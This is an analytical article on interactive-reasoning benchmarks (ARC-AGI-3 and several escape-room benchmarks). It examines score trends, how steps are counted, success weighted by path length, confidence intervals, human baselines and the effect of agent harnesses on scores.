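ARC Prize doesn't tell models how it scores them, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out. A cautious agent therefore can't tell that its caution lowers its score, which is one reason to question whether efficiency is the same as adaptive reasoning.

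Only actions that affect the game count towards an agent's score, so it can reason for as long as it likes before each move without penalty. This favours agents that can predict the result of a move without making it.

### From below 1% to 81%

The next table tracks scores on the semi-private games under ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry notes from one turn to the next. The launch scores come from the benchmark's paper, and the GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scores come from ARC Prize's analysis of those models. The Claude Opus 4.8 score is from The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the GPT-5.6 Sol score is from OpenAI's post. The September score is from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

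| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March (launch) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| | Grok 4.20 | 0.10% |
| Between March and July | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
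| | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% |

With a *Provider Adapter*, a harness that keeps the model's own reasoning between moves, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the benchmark in September. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5% with the same harness.

The squaring makes the improvement look more sudden than it was. An agent that completes every level scores 11% if it takes three times as many actions as a human, and 69% if it takes 1.2 times as many. Some of the jump between July and September may therefore come from agents taking fewer actions on levels they could already complete. But the spring models' scores of below 1% show that they completed very little beyond the tutorial levels, so the later models must also have got much further.

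Training on similar games may also have caused some of the gain. ARC Prize believes that this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles. As evidence, it notes that Gemini 3's reasoning used the puzzles' number-to-colour code, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes such training less useful. It could still teach a model general habits for exploring an unknown grid, and the published scores can't show how much of the gain came from this.

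The human baseline overstates how well typical people do, because its median includes only people who completed the level. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, with unfinished levels counted as zero. The semi-private games are harder, so GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on them was probably already better than the average tester would have done.

An agent can score 100% without matching the baseline on every level, because extra credit for a fast level can make up for a slow one in the same game. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This figure must refer to its runs with the Provider Adapter, since an agent that beat the baseline on so many levels would score far above 62.7%.

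### How models misread the games in spring

ARC Prize examined 160 runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why the models scored so low. It wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but not how it helped reach the goal. In cd82, Opus had worked out by step 4 that one key rotated the container and by step 6 that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to recreate the target. In cn04, it correctly identified that it could rotate a shape and then place it, but it pursued the wrong goal of making whole shapes overlap. It also mistook changes in the top row of the grid for progress.

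Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as *Breakout*, the arcade game with a bat and a ball, when the level was about combining keys. Models also thought they recognised *Tetris*, *Frogger* and *Pong*. They made these associations even though the designers had removed cultural symbols from the grid.

Winning a level did not always help an agent with the next one. In ka59, Opus finished level 1 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on targets to fill them. It scored 2.04% for the game. The level 1 win added little because the first of the seven levels is worth at most 1/28 of the score, or 3.6%.

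Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and stick to it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to them. In ar25, GPT-5.5 described the movements as mirrored, then considered whether the game was *Tetris* or Tower of Hanoi.

ARC Prize doesn't report how many failures each habit caused. It also had to run GPT-5.5 in a special mode to see the model's reasoning, which may have changed how it played. OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so some of the apparent indecision may come from models having to interpret the game again on each turn.

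### Astra's rules and shorthand

GPT-6 Astra did much better at turning observations into rules. ARC Prize reports that the model built compact *symbolic world models*, which are descriptions of how a game works as a set of logical rules. It also invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning its moves.

For cd82, an invented version of such notes might look like this:

- K3: container turns 90°
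- K5: container dips, paint covers the side facing down
- Goal: canvas = corner pattern
- Plan: K3, K3, K5

An agent with rules like these can predict the result of a plan before pressing anything. If the prediction is wrong, it can identify the rule to change. Opus had the facts behind the first two lines within six steps, but it had not worked out the goal it needed to use them.

This fits Astra's low action counts, since RHAE penalizes moves but not thinking. The results at different reasoning settings are also consistent with it. Under the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The maximum setting was also cheaper, at about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because Astra needed fewer moves and so fewer calls to the model. But ARC Prize did not test how Astra plays without the shorthand it observed, so it is unclear whether the notes helped Astra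 play well or Astra wrote good notes because it understood the games.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that also uses written rules. The agent tests an idea about a game with a short series of actions. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, so they remain available after the model's context has filled up. Its best version scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this score to many design and training choices together, so the written rules explain at most part of it.

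### The 2026 competition

The final results of the ARC-AGI-3 competition came out on 4 December 2026. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, the winner of the 2025 preview, won with a score of 72.56%. Yi-Chia Chen's entry, Fields Model, came second. Nobody won the $700,000 Grand Prize, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* lists as the reward for a score of 100%.

Tufa Labs' score and GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% under the standard harness measure different things, although they look similar. Competitors could build and train their systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, while ARC Prize tries to test commercial models without special preparation. Competitors also had far less computing power. Frieder's agent, for example, ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card for nine hours, with no internet access. The games were different too, because the competition uses the 55 that ARC Prize keeps fully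 private.

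## How many steps does each take, and is a step the same thing in each?

A player who already knows the solution needs about 108 steps to finish an EscapeBench game and about 27 to leave a VisEscape room. These counts aren't directly comparable, because the benchmarks define a step differently. A VisEscape agent uses a step just to turn towards another wall, while an MM-Escape agent can turn, walk across the room and pick something up in a single step. The table gives average counts and their units, and leaves a cell empty where there is no comparable figure.

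| Benchmark | What counts as a step | Reference solution | People | Agent | Step cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeBench | One action, such as a move, a click or a typed code | 107.8 | 257.8 | 690.3 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024) | None, but a hint after 50 actions without progress |
| VisEscape | One choice from a list, or a typed answer to a lock | 27.2 | 52.8 | 286.7 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024) | 300, or 100 without progress |
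| MM-Escape, levels 1, 2 and 3 | One reply, which can combine several movements and a grab | | 5.7, 13.6, 21.5 | 11.3, 36.7, 50.2 (GPT-4o, 2024) | 50, 75, 100 |
| EscapeCraft-4D, levels 1, 2 and 3 | One turn in an extended version of the same simulator | | | 16.8, 27.7, 50.4 (Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 2025) | 50, 65, 80 |
| AgentEscapeBench, 5, 10, 15 and 20 nodes | One tool call | 9.0, 18.2, 27.7, 36.6 | | 13.1, 36.0, 58.7, 101.2 (Claude Opus 4.6, 2026) | 200 at 25 nodes |
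| TextQuests | One typed command | Up to hundreds | | | 500 |
| FlashAdventure | One mouse click or key press | | | 225 in one game (COAST harness, 2025) | 1,000 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | One key press, undo or click on a cell | | From under 5 to about 50 per level in one game | Fewer than the median person on 96% of levels (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) | 5 times the human baseline on each level |

The unit can change even within one benchmark. AgentEscapeBench caps 25-node rooms at 200 actions, but GPT-5.4 averaged 213.6 tool calls in the smaller 20-node rooms. The cap probably counts turns, since an agent can make several calls in one turn, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in its twelve-turn run.

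### One errand in three units

Suppose an agent is facing a locked door, and the key is on a table behind it. This invented errand would take a different number of steps in each of three benchmarks:

- *EscapeBench, 4 steps*: move to the table, click on the key, move back to the door, apply the key.
- *VisEscape, 7 steps*: turn to the opposite wall, inspect the table, take the key, step back, turn to the first wall, inspect the door, unlock it.
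- *MM-Escape, 2 steps*: turn, walk to the table, look down and grab the key, all in one reply. Then turn, walk back and use the key on the door in another.

MM-Escape allows the freest movement and has the lowest step count. But an agent that did the errand in two steps would be moving without seeing where it was going, because it gets a new picture only after each reply. Checking its aim before grabbing takes another step, so the count partly measures how often the agent stops to look.

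The other units differ in how much one step can do and in how the agent chooses it. A single tool call in AgentEscapeBench can decrypt a message, while a mouse click in FlashAdventure may only open a drawer. In TextQuests the agent has to think of a command that a 1980s game will accept, whereas a VisEscape agent chooses from a list of options.

EscapeCraft-4D counts simulated seconds as well as steps. Combining movements can lower the step count, but it doesn't give the agent more time before a clue disappears.

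Checkpoints are only a rough measure of length, but they depend less than steps do on how an agent moves. Lim and colleagues count an average of 8.4 per room in VisEscape, and Qian and colleagues count over 1,200 across 36 game settings in EscapeBench, or about 33 in each. The reference solution takes about 3.2 steps per checkpoint in both benchmarks. By this measure, an EscapeBench game is about four times as long as a VisEscape room, although the designers may have defined checkpoints differently.

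### Why thinking is free

RHAE, the ARC-AGI-3 score, counts actions and leaves out reasoning because comparing agents with people requires a unit they share. A key press is the same event for both, but nobody can count a person's thoughts in tokens. Players also learn about an unfamiliar game by acting, so a low count means the player needed little evidence to work out what to do.

The escape-room benchmarks don't count private reasoning as steps either, so an agent can lower its step count by doing more work between steps. Qian and colleagues' improved agent cut GPT-4o's average from 724 steps to 453, but they estimate that it needs about 1.2 times as many model calls as the basic agent.

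People also spend very different amounts of time on each step. In one VisEscape room they averaged 41 steps and 106 seconds. In another they averaged 51 steps and 530 seconds, which is five times as long for about a quarter more steps.

### Dividing by the reference solution

A simple correction is to divide the number of steps a player took by the length of the reference solution.

| Benchmark | People | Agent |
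|---|---|---|
| VisEscape | 1.9 | 10.5 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| EscapeBench | 2.4 | 6.4 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 18.1 (Qwen2.5 7B) |
| AgentEscapeBench, 5 to 20 nodes | | 1.5, 2.0, 2.1, 2.8 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The ratio adjusts for the length of the room, so a long game doesn't look wasteful just because it is long. It also removes much of the difference in units, since both numbers count steps the same way. In the invented keypad room from the first section, the agent took 15 steps where 6 were needed. If turning around didn't count as a step, it would have taken 11 where 4 were needed. That change cuts the agent's count by more than a quarter but only raises the ratio from 2.5 to 2.75.

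Dividing an agent's steps by the reference player's doesn't remove differences in what the reference player is assumed to know. A player who already knows a code can skip the clue in some games but not in others, and skipping it halved the reference solution in the keypad room. Guo and colleagues give a minimum of about 1.8 calls per node, which suggests that their reference player still inspects most of the nodes. If the reference player skipped those inspections, every agent's ratio would be higher.

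The rules for hints also affect the ratio. EscapeBench gives a hint after 50 actions without progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 8.97 hints per game, so about 449 of its 690 steps were the unproductive actions that triggered them. Subtracting 50 steps per hint leaves all twelve models with between about 210 and 370 steps, although their totals range from 690 to 1,950. Most of the variation in EscapeBench's step counts therefore comes from the number of hints.

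A shorter wait before each hint would have made the agents look much more efficient. Qian and colleagues found that agents rarely made progress on their own after 15 idle steps, so the agents would probably have needed most of the same hints anyway. With the same number of hints and a wait of 20 actions, Claude's ratio would be 3.9 instead of 6.4.

People used 4.33 hints per game. If each hint took 50 actions to get, hints would account for 217 of their 258 steps, leaving only 41 for a game that takes 108 even with full knowledge of the solution. People therefore probably got their hints sooner than the agents did, so comparing the human ratio of 2.4 with the agents' 6.4 exaggerates the gap.

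### Failures that count as long runs

VisEscape's 10.5 is even less reliable, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly ever escaped and Lim and colleagues count each failure as 300 steps. They also stop an attempt after 100 steps without significant progress. LLaVA-OneVision-7B completed about 1% of the checkpoints, so most of its attempts probably ended at around step 100. Its average is still exactly 300, because the average for a model that fails this often reflects the penalty rather than the steps it took.

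Claude escaped in 4 of 60 attempts in the version of its results with a 6.7% success rate. Its average over all attempts was 286.7 steps. If the 56 failures count as 300 steps each, the four escapes took about 100 steps on average. That is 3.7 times the length of the reference solution, compared with 10.5 times for all attempts.

Lim and colleagues can't have counted people's failures the same way as Claude's, at 300 steps each. In one room only one person in four escaped, but the average was 63.3 steps. Three failures at 300 steps would have made it at least 225. The averages of 52.8 steps for people and 286.7 for Claude were therefore calculated differently, although they appear in the same column.

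The same calculation works for MM-Escape, where Wang and colleagues give models that never escape an average equal to the cap.

| Level | People | GPT-4o, all rooms | GPT-4o, escapes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 36.7 | 22.4 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 50.2 | About 30 |

(People's figure for level 3 covers only the eleven rooms where the note came first. Over all 21 rooms, their average was 20.9.)

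With failures included, GPT-4o took 2.0, 2.7 and 2.3 times as many steps as people at the three levels. Counting only its escapes, the ratios are 2.0, 1.6 and 1.4. These exclude the rooms GPT-4o found hardest from its average but not from people's, so they misleadingly suggest that it got closer to people as the rooms got harder. Neither column is a fair measure of efficiency without the success rate next to it.

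### SPL in two parts

SPL avoids having to choose a step count for failures, because a failed episode earns nothing however long it lasted. The formula in the first section can also be written as a product:

SPL = success rate × average of *L* / max(*P*, *L*) over the successful episodes

Suppose a room's reference solution takes *L* = 27 steps and an agent tries the room three times. It escapes once in *P* = 27 steps, which earns 1, and once in *P* = 54 steps, which earns 27/54 = 0.5. The third attempt fails. The success rate is 2/3 and the average credit per escape is 0.75, so success weighted by path length (SPL) is 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.50.

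Dividing a published SPL by the success rate gives the credit per escape. The next table lists the results for VisEscape, including the runs in which Lim and colleagues gave the models software for memory and reasoning.

| Player | Success rate | SPL | Credit per escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.5% | 51.3% | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7% | 3.35% | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added software | 21.7% | 10.92% | 0.50 |
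| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 0.60% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o with added software | 13.3% | 3.91% | 0.29 |

Claude's escapes were not much less direct than people's. What separated them was how often they escaped at all.

Lim and colleagues conclude from the higher SPL and lower step counts that the added software makes agents more efficient as well as more successful. Claude's SPL rose only because it escaped more often, since its credit per escape stayed the same. Its average escape shortened from about 100 steps to about 67, but one slow escape among the original four could explain that. GPT-4o's credit per escape rose, but the earlier figure comes from only two escapes.

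SPL depends on the reference solution and on the step cap. A lower cap turns slow escapes into failures, although these would have scored low anyway, since an escape that takes ten times as many steps as the reference solution scores only 0.1.

### Agents that stop early

If failures keep their actual length, an agent can get a low count by giving up. In AgentEscapeBench's 20-node rooms, GPT-5 averaged 120.4 calls and GPT-5.4 averaged 213.6. GPT-5 looks almost twice as efficient, but it escaped from only 20.0% of the rooms, compared with 53.3% for GPT-5.4. Guo and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 ended its attempts too soon. (They also call its count the lowest at this level, but their own table gives Claude Opus 4.6 only 101.2.)

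The change from 15 to 20 nodes supports their explanation. GPT-5 made only 12 more calls on average in the larger rooms, while the share of hidden nodes it discovered fell from 69% to 28%. Its ratio of calls to the minimum improved from 3.9 to 3.3 even though its success rate halved.

The number of calls per solved node ranks the models more sensibly than total calls does. In 20-node rooms, Claude Opus 4.6 made about 6 calls per solved node, GPT-5.4 made 16 and GPT-5 made 24.

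Something similar seems to have happened in EscapeCraft-4D. Gemini 3 Pro Preview escaped from three of the eleven level 3 rooms and averaged 50.4 steps. If all eight failed runs had reached the cap of 80, the average would have been at least 58. Some of them must have ended earlier, so Gemini's lower average is not good evidence that it searched more efficiently than GPT-4o, which averaged 59.3. Dong and colleagues list 81 steps, one more than the cap, for the models that never escaped from these rooms, so the reported averages mix full-length failures with shorter ones.

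### A longer room is not always harder

Even a perfect step count would not measure difficulty, because one step can contain a very large choice. The lock in EscapeBench's licence-plate puzzle takes eight digits, so it has

10<sup>8</sup> = 100,000,000

possible entries, and typing one of them is a single step. An agent that chooses among three actions 16 times in a row has

3<sup>16</sup> = 43,046,721

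possible sequences. The one step at the lock offers more than twice as many possibilities as the 16 steps together.

The number of possibilities doesn't determine how hard a puzzle is either, because that number depends on what the player knows. An agent that has worked out the numbers 05, 06 and 2011 can arrange them in only six ways. GPT-4o's wrong answer was one of the six, so it would have needed at most five more guesses to open the lock.

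Without such a clue, a VisEscape agent that used all 300 of its steps to guess at a four-digit lock would have a 3% chance of opening it. A wild guess counts as one step, the same as a well-reasoned answer. Lim and colleagues checked by hand how often models guessed at locks without justification. LLaVA-v1.6-34B did so in 70% of its answers and solved no locks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did and solved 21%.

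Length also had little to do with difficulty for people in VisEscape. Across the 20 rooms, the correlation between their average number of steps and their success rate is only about -0.18. Everyone escaped from a room that took 77 steps on average, but only half escaped from one that took 38. In the room with the lowest success rate, people completed 97% of the checkpoints but only one in four escaped, so most of the difficulty was apparently in the last few steps.

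## How large are the benchmarks, and how precise are their scores?

AgentEscapeBench has 270 rooms and VisEscape has 20. A program assembled AgentEscapeBench's rooms from a small stock of parts, so an agent that mishandles one common tool can fail in many of them. Its scores are therefore not proportionally more informative than VisEscape's. For this reason, the table lists the number of tasks, the contents of each task and the number of distinct designs separately.

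| Benchmark | Tasks | What one task contains | Different designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeBench | 36 game settings | About 33 checkpoints | 12 games |
| VisEscape | 20 rooms | About 54 views, 6 pieces of furniture, 5 items and 1 or 2 visual quizzes | 20 rooms |
| MM-Escape | 63 scenes | About 15 to 20 objects, most of them irrelevant | 5 prop chains in the single rooms |
| EscapeCraft-4D | 66 rooms | A door and, above level 1, a recording to play | 6 types of game |
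| AgentEscapeBench | 270 rooms | 5 to 25 tools and items | 270 arrangements of 54 templates |
| TextQuests | 25 games | A full commercial text adventure | About 20, if each series counts once |
| TALES | 122 games | From about 6 steps to over 500 | 54 adventures and 4 groups of synthetic games |
| FlashAdventure | 34 games | In most games, 4 to 12 milestones | Slightly under 34, because some share a series |
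| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games | At least 6 levels (183 in the public games) | 135 games |

Qian and colleagues made an easy and a difficult version of each EscapeBench game, but including them hardly changes the average number of hints a model needs. GPT-4o needed 10.3 hints per game over all 36 settings and 9.8 over the 12 normal versions alone. Llama 3.1 70B needed 14.5 and 14.7, respectively.

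The total number of scenes in MM-Escape is unclear. Wang and colleagues report 63 scenes, which is 20 more than their 43 single rooms. Ten two-room games would account for the other 20, but the results cover three combinations of rooms, apparently with about ten games each.

### One room can be worth nine points

MM-Escape has 11 rooms at level 2, so each room accounts for 9 percentage points of the escape rate. The 18-point gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro comes from a difference of two rooms escaped.

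A *95% confidence interval* shows how much such a score might owe to chance. It gives a range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a version that works for small samples. For a success rate *p* in *n* independent tasks, with *z* = 1.96, it is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For GPT-4o's 8 escapes in 11 rooms, the formula gives (0.902 ± 0.316) / 1.349, or about 43% to 90%. The next table applies it to some scores from earlier sections.

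| Player and test | Successes | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, MM-Escape level 2 | 11 of 11 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-4o, MM-Escape level 2 | 8 of 11 | 72.7% | 43% to 90% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, MM-Escape level 2 | 6 of 11 | 54.5% | 28% to 79% |
| People, AgentEscapeBench at 25 nodes | 24 of 30 | 80.0% | 63% to 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AgentEscapeBench at 25 nodes | 18 of 30 | 60.0% | 42% to 75% |
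| GPT-5.4, AgentEscapeBench at 25 nodes | 13 of 30 | 43.3% | 27% to 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, AgentEscapeBench at 25 nodes | 4 of 30 | 13.3% | 5% to 30% |
| Best agents, FlashAdventure | 2 of 34 | 5.9% | 2% to 19% |

At 25 nodes, Claude was clearly better than Gemini, but its interval overlaps GPT-5.4's. The overlap doesn't rule out a difference, because both models played the same 30 rooms and a room-by-room comparison is more sensitive. The strongest evidence for Claude would be if it solved all 13 of the rooms that GPT-5.4 solved, plus five more. If the models were equally good, each of those five rooms would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance that all five would favour the same model is 2 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 6%. Even in that case, the evidence would fall just short of the usual 5% standard.

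Across all levels, people solved 240 of the 270 rooms (an interval of 85% to 92%) and Claude solved about 213 (74% to 83%). We can be fairly confident that people did better overall, but the 20-point gap at the hardest level could easily be 5 points or 35.

Small benchmarks can still detect large differences. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games of DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. With a basic harness, it won 11 games at medium reasoning effort and 19 at maximum effort, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. With the researchers' own harness, it won 19, 20 and 21 games at medium, high and maximum effort. Each of those increases is a single game, which is almost no evidence about whether more effort helped.

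The number of tasks also makes some errors easy to spot, because only certain percentages are possible:

- Guo and colleagues give Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of 71.0% at 20 nodes. With 60 rooms and one run in each, the nearest possible scores are 70.0% and 71.7%.
- Of the two success rates that Lim and colleagues give for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in VisEscape, 6.7% is possible with 60 attempts and 6.3% isn't.
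- Wang and colleagues give Doubao 1.5 Pro 91.91% at level 1 of MM-Escape, where 10 escapes in 11 rooms would be 90.91%.

These are probably typing errors and don't affect any conclusion. The appendix to *How Do Multimodal Large Language Models Handle Complex Multimodal Reasoning?*, the published version of Wang and colleagues' paper, contains a stranger number. It lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet's escape rate as 37.5% in the ten level 3 rooms where the key came first. That is three out of eight, so Claude may not have played all ten rooms.

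### Why 60 attempts can be worth 20

The Wilson formula assumes that each task is a separate test. Lim and colleagues ran each model three times in each of 20 rooms, which makes 60 attempts. But if a model can't solve the quiz in one room, it will probably fail there all three times, so the second and third failures add little information.

A standard correction divides the number of attempts *N* by a factor that depends on the number of attempts per room, *m*, and the correlation between attempts in the same room, *ρ*:

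Effective attempts = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

The 60 attempts are equivalent to 60 independent attempts if *ρ* = 0, 30 if *ρ* = 0.5, and 20, one for each room, if *ρ* = 1.

Lim and colleagues publish room-by-room results for people but not for agents. Four people tried each room. Everyone escaped from ten of the rooms, and the 14 failures were in the other ten. The correlation between attempts at the same room is therefore only about 0.1, so the 80 human attempts give about as much precision as 63 independent ones. Repeated attempts by one model are probably more alike than attempts by four different people. EscapeBench and MM-Escape set the models' sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. Running such an agent again in the same room would add very little information, so more precise scores would require new rooms.

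Levels of one game are even more closely connected. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent that gets stuck on level 3 automatically scores nothing for level 4 and beyond, and an agent that has understood level 3 is better prepared for the rest. The 183 public levels therefore amount to 25 independent tests, or somewhat more. The problem was worse in the 2025 preview, where three private games with eight to ten levels each decided the final ranking, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). An agent whose method happened to suit one of those games could gain about a third of all the levels.

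We can roughly estimate the maximum error in ARC-AGI-3's current scores from the number of semi-private games, which is 55. The margin of error would be largest if every game scored either 0 or 100%. In that case, it would be about 12 points either way for GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% and about 10 for Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2%. The real margins are probably smaller, since many games will have scores in between. Chance can't explain the rise from below 1% since March, but it might explain the 11-point gap between these two models.

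Games in a series also resemble one another. TextQuests, by Phan and colleagues, includes three *Zork* games, the *Enchanter* trilogy, and *Planetfall* with its sequel *Stationfall*. An agent that has learned how magic works in *Enchanter* has an advantage in its sequel *Sorcerer*. In FlashAdventure, both games that the best agents finished belong to the *Grim Tales* series, so the 5.9% could reflect a single lucky match between the agents and one designer's style.

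### Hand-made rooms and generated rooms

*FlashAdventure* describes its 34 games as the largest collection in any video game benchmark of its kind, which gives an idea of how small hand-made benchmarks are. EscapeBench took eight annotators to produce 12 games. Qian and colleagues tried to have GPT-4o write games instead, but it often left out objects that the player needed and couldn't keep the difficulty even. Each of its games had about 12 checkpoints, compared with 33 in the hand-made ones, and the ideas were weaker. One was to read an ancient scroll with a magnifying glass. (This was a 2024 model, and a current one would probably do better.)

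A language model designed the logic of each room in VisEscape, and the researchers checked it and built the 3D objects. Their prompt asked for about five pieces of furniture, five items and five interactions, and told the model that the game didn't need to be particularly creative. The rooms therefore share many parts, with only 37 types among their 311 interactions. But the researchers made all 27 visual quizzes by hand, and no two are the same. Most failures happen at these quizzes, so the repetition elsewhere matters less.

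In MM-Escape, a program places the furniture and props. It can produce an endless supply of new layouts, but the single-room puzzles use only five prop chains. Wang and colleagues argue that generating new rooms prevents a model from memorising them. However, a model trained on such rooms could learn to look for a note, open the box and take the key to the door, and it would do well in any new room from the same program. Dong and colleagues built EscapeCraft-4D on the same simulator, so more rooms there would also mostly test searching and movement.

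AgentEscapeBench varies the puzzle by connecting its parts in new ways. Guo and colleagues wrote 54 templates: 32 tools, 16 items, 4 containers and 2 final tools. The 270 rooms have 3,750 nodes in total, so each template appears about 70 times on average. The program rejects a room if it uses the same parts and the same types of connection as an earlier one, but two accepted rooms can differ by just one connection. If a model regularly gives one tool the wrong input, that one error will cause failures in many rooms, and the true uncertainty will be larger than the Wilson intervals indicate.

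Generating rooms with a program makes scores easier to interpret. The 60 rooms at 20 nodes are a random sample of the rooms the program could make at that size, so an agent's success rate estimates how it would do on the rest. Guo and colleagues could also halve the width of their intervals by generating four times as many rooms, although running 16 models on them would be expensive. The 25 games in TextQuests are most of what one company published in the 1980s, not a random sample of a larger set, and nobody can add to them.

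ARC Prize controls the design of its games by making them by hand, but it deliberately made the public games a poor sample of the private ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, had about ten public tasks for each private one. The new benchmark has more than four private games for each public one. Because the public and private games share few mechanics, even a narrow confidence interval for a score on the public games is not a reliable guide to performance on the private ones.

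### Who the people were

The human baselines are samples too, and most of them are small or poorly described.

| Benchmark | People | Attempts per task | Who they were | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeBench | Not reported | Not reported | Nearly all had played before | Average |
| VisEscape | 20 | 4 | Some familiar with escape rooms, some not | Average |
| MM-Escape | Not reported | 1 | Not reported | Average |
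| AgentEscapeBench | Not reported | 1 | Not reported | Success rate |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 | Usually 10 or more | Members of the public | Median of those who completed each level |

In EscapeBench, 20% of the players called themselves skilled, 40% said they might be and 40% said not really. If those shares are exact, the number of players is a multiple of five and could be just five. FlashAdventure's human score of 51.0% doesn't match any whole number of games out of 34, but it does match 52 of 102 attempts, which suggests three attempts per game.

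VisEscape tested four people per room, too few to estimate the human escape rate for any one room precisely. In the hardest room, one of the four escaped, which is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from 5% to 70%.

Larger human studies exist outside escape rooms. *VISTA* (2026) describes the AI GameStore benchmark, for which 106 people recruited online each played ten randomly chosen games for two minutes per game. For Baby Vision, a set of visual puzzles, 16 graduates each answered all 388 questions. When everyone does every task, researchers can separate hard questions from weak players, which they can't do when one person tries each room.

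The choice of summary statistic affects the human score as much as the sample does. In VisEscape, people escaped in 82.5% of attempts, but every room had at least one person who escaped, so the human score could also be reported as 100%. ARC Prize's stricter rule, that at least two people must finish each game, would remove only one room.

People also learn between tasks. Each VisEscape player did four rooms, and by the fourth they knew how the locks and controls worked. A person who did several AgentEscapeBench rooms would have seen the same tools more than once. The agents started each room with no memory of the others, so practice may explain part of the human lead.

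AgentEscapeBench's human results contain a contradiction. Guo and colleagues write that every room was solved by at least one person, which they offer as the strongest evidence that the rooms are sound. But they also write that each room in the human baseline was tried once, by one person, so each failure means an unsolved room. At 25 nodes, people succeeded in 80% of the 30 rooms, which leaves six unsolved. Over all five levels, the success rates imply 1, 3, 9, 11 and 6 failures, or 30 unsolved rooms in total.

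Both statements can be true if other people solved those 30 rooms in a separate round of checking, but the paper doesn't describe one. The program confirms that the tools produce an answer, but not that the clues are enough for a player to find it. If the six unsolved rooms at 25 nodes were faulty, no player could score above 80% there, and Claude's 18 successes would be 75% of the solvable rooms instead of 60% of all 30. Reading the agents' logs could partly settle this, since any room an agent solved without guessing must be solvable.

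## How much of a score comes from hints, memory and other software?

The software around a model, called a harness, can affect its score more than the choice of model does. In EscapeBench, Llama 3.1 70B needed 7.9 hints per game with an improved harness, while the stronger GPT-4o needed 10.3 with the basic one. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness in September 2026 and up to 99.9% with another.

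### A task list and a guess about each tool

EscapeAgent, Qian and colleagues' improved harness for EscapeBench, adds two modules to their basic agent. The basic agent already writes out its reasoning before each action but keeps only its last ten actions in memory.

The *Reflection* module keeps a list of unsolved tasks. After any action other than a move, the model can add a task, record a failed attempt or delete a finished task. An entry might record that a door has a keyhole and that a hammer didn't open it.

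The *Foresight* module runs when the agent picks up a tool or adds a task to the list. It uses the model to match tools with tasks they might solve, and the agent tries each match in turn. If there are no matches, the agent keeps exploring.

With both modules, GPT-4o needed 5.0 hints per game, close to the 4.3 that people needed. Llama 3.1 70B went from 14.5 hints to 7.9, but Yi-1.5 34B only went from 24.0 to 22.6. The modules rely on the model to identify unsolved tasks and propose sensible actions, so a weak model may benefit little from them.

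Qian and colleagues also ran an *ablation*, a test that removes one part at a time to see what it contributes. The table shows hints per game across the 12 games at normal difficulty.

| Harness | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 9.8 | 14.7 |
| Reflection only | 6.8 | 11.3 |
| Foresight only | 7.2 | 11.0 |
| Both (EscapeAgent) | 5.0 | 7.2 |

Either module alone gave roughly half the full improvement. In this table, Reflection does better than Foresight only for GPT-4o, although Qian and colleagues write that it often does better.

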